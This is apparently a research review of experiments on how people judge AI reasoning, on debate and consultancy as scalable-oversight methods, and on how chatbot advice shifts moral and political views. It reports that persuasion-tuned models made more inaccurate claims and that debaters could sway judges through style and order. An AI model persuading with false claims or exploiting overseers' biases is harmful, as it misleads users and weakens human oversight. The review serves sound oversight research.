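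Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning, in six formats, on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. In some examples the researchers had put a mistake in one step, and participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Flagged an error in sound reasoning | Found the planted error |
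|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

People liked the plan format best but judged the plain steps more accurately, so preferences were again a poor guide to what helps. The false alarm rates come from few cases, though. They could reflect counts such as 2 false alarms in 26 examples for plain steps and 5 in 24 for smaller problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in finding planted errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is less likely to be due to chance.

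People do well on such tasks because they can redo a step of arithmetic or compare a fact with the text in front of them. This may also be why ChatGPT-5's comments on law-school admission questions helped students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, since a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning did not help doctors reject wrong diagnoses.

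Readers have much less to check when the question is moral. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

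| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half of the missing steps. Missing steps are also the most common fault in practice. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, they found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because people often leave out steps they think are too obvious to state.

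The explicit question about errors probably made participants more watchful than they would be in everyday use.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Among those who saw flawed reasoning, people who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. People who noticed it gave ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. Readers may skim an argument when they already believe its conclusion, as the hidden-instruction test by Spillner and colleagues suggested. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have made them disagree with the verdict. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

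They also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error 50% of the time when the tone was hesitant and 41% when it was confident, although their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as caused people to miss some real errors.

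An AI system could check the reasoning for the reader, but missing steps are hard for AI systems to find too. Park and colleagues found that models caught 31% of missing steps when given a generic instruction to look for errors, and 79% when the instruction listed the types of error. In both cases, the models wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. An instruction aimed at missing steps raised the share found to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

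## Does hearing arguments for both sides help?

Someone who reads only one argument has to notice what it leaves out on their own. In Park and colleagues' experiment, most people failed to notice a missing step in a model's moral reasoning. An adviser arguing for the opposite answer has a motive to point out such gaps, and a weak argument may look weaker beside a strong one. But a second argument may only cancel the effect of the first, as seemed to happen in Bansal and colleagues' pilot, which gave people reasons for two answers.

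### An explanation for each verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest version of the idea. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages from a search tool; ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation; two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false; or the passages together with the single explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

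| What people saw with the claim | Right when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Right when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| An explanation for each verdict | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Search passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

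Only the two groups given a single explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict, so for the other groups "discernment" means how much more often their own answers matched that verdict when it was right than when it was wrong.

The second explanation clearly reduced overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Overall accuracy, calculated from the two rates, was about 69%, compared with 74% for people who saw one explanation and 73% for those who saw the passages. Part of this loss comes from withholding the AI's verdict, and Miller's evaluative AI would have the same problem. Discernment rose by 7 points, but with 16 people per group that could easily be chance. People did at least as well with the search passages, although they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute with a single explanation.

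People who read both explanations said in about 42% of their comments that they had picked the more convincing one, and in another 27% that both explanations had pointed to the same answer. For example, ChatGPT's defence of a false claim about the only original sled from *Citizen Kane* included the fact that there had been more than one sled. A model better at arguing for false claims would give readers fewer such clues.

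On another claim, the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins according to one explanation and fifth according to the other. Both cited Wikipedia. A reader without the passages could see that one must be wrong, but not which.

### One adviser or two

A more elaborate version of the idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two advisers argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

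Experimenters test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person questioning one language model is in the same position as this judge. Consultancy is therefore the closest match to an ordinary AI explanation. The big difference is that the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they choose the wrong one.

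In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had the whole story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges could stop whenever they felt ready, with a small penalty for each extra round. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debating team, took turns as advisers and judges.

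Judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, a dishonest consultant had withheld key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted, and the judge had failed to draw it out. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before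 either debater could reply.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result from AI advisers on the same kind of question. The advisers were GPT-4-Turbo, and a second AI picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, compared with about 40% without help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

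Khan and colleagues also found that, with AI judges, more persuasive consultants led to more mistakes and more persuasive debaters led to fewer. Michael and colleagues' results were in the same direction. Accuracy was lower with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, and higher with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, although neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. If this pattern holds for human judges and newer models, then as AI systems become more persuasive, debate will help judges more and a single AI's explanation will mislead them more often.

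Both experiments gave judges something they could trust. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a subject on which people already had opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. GPT-4o had reference sources and cited them in its arguments.

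In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims covered ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge took part in one debate or consultancy, and the debaters had no source text to quote from.

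| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Scientific and technical topics | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15-point advantage for debate among people with mainstream views, but that is the gap between debate and consultancy, and half of it arose because consultancy made those people less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was under 5 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

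A single adviser could also mislead judges. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. When a consultant argued against a wrong one, the judge switched about three quarters of the time. Judges were therefore responding partly to the quality of the arguments, but not enough to reliably reject bad ones.

The debate group's gain in Carro and colleagues' study, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but their evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The debate group started about 10 points behind the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be due to an unlucky start. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be chance, as could the difference between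 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing.

Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. This group scored 58.4%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but this score too was not significantly better than guessing.

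Judges' answers were more accurate when combined. Group votes weighted by each judge's confidence after the debate were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussing the case with other judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

How the advisers argue can also mislead people judging a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the right person.

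Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order. However, that side always went first in two of their four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect differences in how difficult the stories were.

Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. The difference may arise because careful readers are more likely to mention physical evidence. But the result fits the experiments with quotations, where judges also had more reliable evidence than the advisers' interpretations.

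### When the adviser is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is useful in experiments because judges can't raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. By the accuracy formula, a good score has to come from discernment. Michael and colleagues also intended consultancy as a worst case, representing an AI that has learned to sound truthful because people rewarded it for that.

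Most real advisers are right far more often than the consultants in these experiments, which can change the result. The figures from the COVID-19 experiment imply that judges agreed with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. If they had agreed at the same rates with a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would have scored about 75%, compared with 70% after debate. Debate and consultancy would lead to equal scores if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 86%.

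These estimates are rough, since people would probably trust a better consultant more. They also don't account for how harmful each mistake would be. When the COVID-19 consultant was wrong, judges were right only about 37% of the time, so debate might still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer would be disastrous.

A fairer comparison would let the AI choose which answer to defend, a setup researchers call open consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did not test this either, because they also told their consultants which side to take.

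In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online workers answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. It had got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly, and they told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Before the conversation, half of the participants read the AI's arguments for each of the two answers.

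People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 75%. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments did significantly better, and Recchia and colleagues found no comparable drop on the questions it got right. This is a better result than in Si and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people here could still ask the AI which answer it preferred. But the AI got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so improvement on those raises the total score only a little. If all 4 points came from those questions, accuracy on them rose by about 16 points.

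Reading both arguments also made people more cautious about the AI in general. The odds they gave its answer roughly tripled during the conversation, while the odds others gave rose fivefold. Because the AI was right three times in four, this caution made their stated probabilities less accurate on average.

Recchia and colleagues found that 72 people gave the right answer to the question the AI had got wrong. Of these, 40 had drawn contradictory statements out of the AI, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In 20 other cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. An AI that was consistently wrong, or that lied competently, would not have helped in either way.

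### Research that confirms the wrong answer

The second experiment let people check the AI's claims against outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each one, they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also got a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they could research to test its answer.

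The list did not help. Freelancers who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Legal, medical and language experts had judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information, but it should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers on average. Offering a later batch of freelancers a $15 bonus for each question they answered correctly did not remove the problem.

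Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. An AI's explanation usually contains several claims, and some may be true even if the conclusion is false. Someone who looks up the true claims and confirms them may take them as evidence for the conclusion.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. If their mistakes differed from GPT-4's, a person who combined the two sources well should have beaten both, but the freelancers did not. The comparison can't show more than that, because the group was small and not randomly assigned. To show that seeing the answer first caused the problem, an experiment would need a randomly assigned group who did their research before seeing it.

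Judges in most debate experiments do not know which answer the AI itself would give. Recchia and colleagues point out that in practice judges will often know or guess. For example, someone judging whether a powerful AI is safe probably expects it to say that it is. Debate would then have to overcome the judge's existing belief, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests this is possible but the gains are modest.

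Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results. In that experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, both on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long texts. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In the reanalysis, people who answered the exam questions correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got them wrong (5.6). The pattern was stronger when the experiment was repeated, but it did not appear on the questions about texts.

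People may have written more messages because a question was hard, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination hurts. But it suggests that people may have got good results simply by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. They could do this without being able to judge the model's arguments. The strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and on exam questions that happens less with each new model.

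## Do reasons change moral and political judgments?

Researchers could count mistakes in the experiments described so far because every question had a right answer. But people disagree about whether it is permissible to sacrifice one life to save five, or how much surveillance a government should carry out. Without knowing which recommendations are wrong, researchers can't score overreliance or discernment.

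Researchers can still measure how far people's judgments follow the advice they get. The advice effect is the share of people who judge an act right when advised in favour of it, minus the share who do so when advised against it. If researchers assign the advice at random, an effect of zero means that the advice made no difference overall, and an effect of 57 points means that at least 57% of people would have reached a different verdict with the opposite advice.

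### Advice with the argument cut out

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used this measure in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* to test whether arguments make moral advice more influential. Their 1,269 American participants considered the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him.

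Each participant read one answer that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, then judged whether it was right to push a man to his death to save five people. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers chose one answer of each kind. Both contained one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For some participants, the researchers deleted the argument and left the advice unchanged. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

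| Adviser | Argument | Judged pushing right, advised for | Judged pushing right, advised against | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The direction of the advice changed the majority verdict in every condition, and adding an argument did not detectably increase the advice's influence. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the effect of the advice was about 6 points smaller with an argument than without, averaged over the two advisers. The 95% interval runs from 16 points smaller to 3 points larger, so these arguments are unlikely to have made the advice much more influential.

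Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it did not (3.29), and the ratings for the moral adviser were similar. But they were no more likely to follow advice that came with an argument, much like the ward managers who praised the reasons in their scheduling software.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy way out of a distressing choice, so people accept whatever advice they get and justify the decision to themselves afterwards. Their evidence is a difference in ratings. People who followed ChatGPT gave it a lower rating for moral authority than people who followed the moral adviser gave the adviser (2.79 against 3.19, with an argument), but they found its advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The advice was worded identically, so the researchers think ChatGPT's followers raised their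 plausibility ratings to make up for its lack of authority.

A simpler explanation is that people who doubt a chatbot's authority follow its advice only if they already find it plausible. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice would then have been more convinced from the start. The ratings fit this explanation, since the gap in plausibility was only 0.19 among all participants but 0.52 among those who followed the advice.

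The arguments may also have added little. Readers already know from the dilemma that five people will die if the stranger lives, so an argument that five lives outweigh one gives them no new information.

The experiment also used only one dilemma and two transcripts from 2022, and by the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT no longer recommended either option in the trolley problem. No participants judged the dilemma without advice, so we can't tell how far each kind of advice moved people. The researchers analysed only people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, which probably excluded some who had paid little attention.

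*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, with similar results. The effect of advice on judgments of the footbridge dilemma was 55 points for the moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT. Advice also changed judgments of the switch dilemma, where someone can divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it.

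Participants were then asked whether they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the verdicts they said they would have reached still depended on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought other participants would have reached the same verdict without the advice, so people saw its influence on others more readily than on themselves. The analysis included only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest failed the questions about the adviser and the advice.

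Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did. But it did not reliably influence some decisions, including those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

### Conversations with newer models

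Real users can argue with a chatbot, and they may already have a view. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then showed them a ChatGPT argument against their verdict. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch version and 37% on the footbridge version.

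People who were less confident, or found the judgment harder, were more likely to change their minds. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that people want relief from a hard choice, but people who are unsure also have good reason to be open to an argument. The experiment had no group that judged twice without a counterargument, so some people may have changed their minds anyway.

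*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to reason either from moral rules or from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate how strongly each person leaned towards rules and, separately, towards consequences.

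After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned 0.90 standard deviations more towards rules than the other group, and people who had talked to the consequence-based chatbot leaned 0.98 more towards consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments and were not merely complying. That is plausible, but people judged the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers. Both chatbots also argued for their views, so the experiment can't show whether advice without arguments would have had the same effect.

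A second experiment with 274 Americans added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and government surveillance, which the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and this was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot also changed people's moral leanings, but this had no significant effect on their views of any policy.

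The researchers had predicted this difference. Someone who focuses on not breaking moral rules may prefer to leave things as they are, while two people who both care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy will do. However, the policy results come from a statistical model that estimates how much of an effect passed through people's moral leanings. The experiment randomised the chatbots but not the leanings, so the evidence that the effect passed through them is partly correlational.

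In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion.

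| Group of ratings | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

When people rate something again, very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle, which is also the direction in which the persuasive chatbot always pushed. Ratings in the neutral chatbot condition began near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. People found the two chatbots about equally convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but measured this only indirectly.

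Other experiments measured people's opinions of AI moral advice but not whether it changed their judgments. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. People who had not seen any advice preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6% of choices. A separate group, who read labelled advice from the columnist and from GPT-4, preferred the columnist's in 53.2% of choices.

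Reading the advice may have overcome some of their reluctance. But the first group chose whom they would like to ask, while the second chose which answer was more useful, and this may explain part of the difference. People still care about the source. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with a moral justification when they believed a human had written it, whether or not one had.

### When the explanation makes the AI look unfair

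A value judgment can also affect how people use an AI on a question that has a right answer. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband".

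In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for people who saw the job-related words. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. Across both groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%.

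These extra overrides did not catch mistakes any more reliably. People who thought the AI was unfair rejected more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, differences that could easily be due to chance. People rated fairness after finishing, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

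The explanations did change how the errors were divided between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook about 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors, a gap of 19.3 points. Job-related highlights widened this gap, while gendered highlights cut it to 9.7 points because people mistook fewer women and more men for teachers.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so whether the smaller gap is an improvement is a value question. The smaller gap also depended on which errors the researchers had chosen. All six of the AI's mistakes fitted gender stereotypes, labeling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. If the AI had erred in the other direction, the same suspicion of stereotypes might have widened the gap.

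### Political persuasion and the accuracy of the facts

Political opinions depend on facts as well as values, so an AI can inform people more about politics than about the footbridge dilemma. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

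GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word text, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Most experiments on explanations have people read a single paragraph, so they may understate the influence of a chatbot that people can question. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained.

To learn what made the models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave them one of eight instructions. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than either. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

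The most persuasive models also became less accurate when they gave more information:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to give information | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. This combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six to seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

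The false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, however, false claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence has to start "grasping at straws".

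People therefore seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence without being able to tell how much of it is true. No group in this study saw only the AI's opinion, so the study can't separate the persuasive effect of the evidence from the effect of learning which side the AI took.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a policy question online for about ten minutes, each defending a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

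This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that tailoring arguments to the person makes them more persuasive. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a miscalculation in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07, not 0.04). In the much larger British experiments, personal information added only about 0.4 points. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including world champions.

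### Informed agreement or borrowed judgment

These results may mean that reasons inform people's value judgments. Someone who opposes a policy because she thinks it will cause deaths should reconsider if she learns from an AI that it will prevent them. She can change her verdict without changing her values, and she is then right to agree with the AI. An argument might also draw her attention to a consideration she had overlooked and, on reflection, cares about.

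The political experiments support this reading best, because factual claims persuaded people more than appeals to their moral values did. The experiment with rule-based chatbots also supports it, since people seemed to apply a way of thinking from the dilemmas to policies.

The other interpretation is that people adopt the AI's verdict and use its reasons only to justify it. The main evidence comes from Krügel and colleagues' experiments, in which people given opposite advice followed it about as much with or without an argument, and most believed they would have reached the same verdict alone. This interpretation would also explain why changes in judgment last. Someone who thinks a borrowed verdict is her own has no reason to abandon it two weeks later, so we can't tell from persistence whether an argument informed her.

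If reasons inform people, advice should influence them less when it comes without reasons, but if reasons only decorate a decision, it should influence them about as much. Among these studies, only Krügel and colleagues' 2025 experiment compared advice with and without reasons, and it used a dilemma where an argument had few facts to add. Both readings may be right about different questions, or about different parts of the same question. A person might learn from the AI what a policy would do but also adopt its view of whether the benefits are worth the costs.

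If a chatbot persuades someone with 22 claims and several are false, she may weigh the evidence by her own values and still reach a judgment she would reject if she knew the truth. Fact-checking could catch the false claims, but it couldn't show whether she had weighed the benefits and drawbacks for herself.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars argue AI advisers should encourage people to examine a dilemma and challenge their own assumptions, not act as moral authorities. Miller similarly proposes an AI that gives evidence without a recommendation.

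An experiment could test whether reasons leave people with better-founded judgments. Participants would consider a real policy question and receive a bare recommendation, the same recommendation with reasons, or accurate facts with no recommendation. Later, everyone would read the strongest case for the other side. If the reasons had informed people's judgments, those who read them should be able to answer the opposing case or explain which part of it changed their minds.

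## What follows for people who must rule on value questions in complex AI proposals?

AI systems increasingly produce plans that the people in charge cannot follow. Some writers suggest that people could leave the technical work to AI and keep deciding the value questions, meaning what matters or which tradeoff is acceptable. They hope that someone who can't check a plan could still settle these questions if the AI explained them well.

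*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government agencies, suggests that AI systems could point out a policy's tradeoffs, winners and losers, while democratic institutions make the choice. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, goes much further. It discusses handing AI systems virtually all the work of managing the risks of AI, while people keep control of "values-loaded decision making", such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for such a division, arguing that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about their own preferences.

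None of the experiments above tested whether people can rule well on value questions in plans they can't follow. Applying their findings here is an inference, and it is safer for some parts of a ruling than for others.

### One plan, three kinds of claim

Suppose a country spends €1 billion a year on flood defence. An AI proposes moving €300 million of it from river embankments in the countryside to sea walls around two cities. The minister who must approve the plan has no training in hydrology. The AI's explanation includes these claims:

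| Claim | Kind of claim | What the minister can do |
|---|---|---|
| The embankments that would lose money protect 12,000 homes | Checkable fact | Ask her staff to count the addresses |
| Without new walls, the cities face a 1 in 50 chance of a serious flood each year | Model assumption | Ask other modellers, but not check it herself |
| Saving about 15 lives a year in the cities justifies more frequent floods in 40 villages | Tradeoff | Decide |

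The earlier findings apply most directly to the number of homes, which has a right answer that someone can look up. People caught more of an AI's mistakes when they had sources or an easily checked route than when they had only an argument.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, only the group that saw its search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than people working alone. When the fact-checker was right, this group was 79.3% accurate, against 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when it was right, but did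 significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong.

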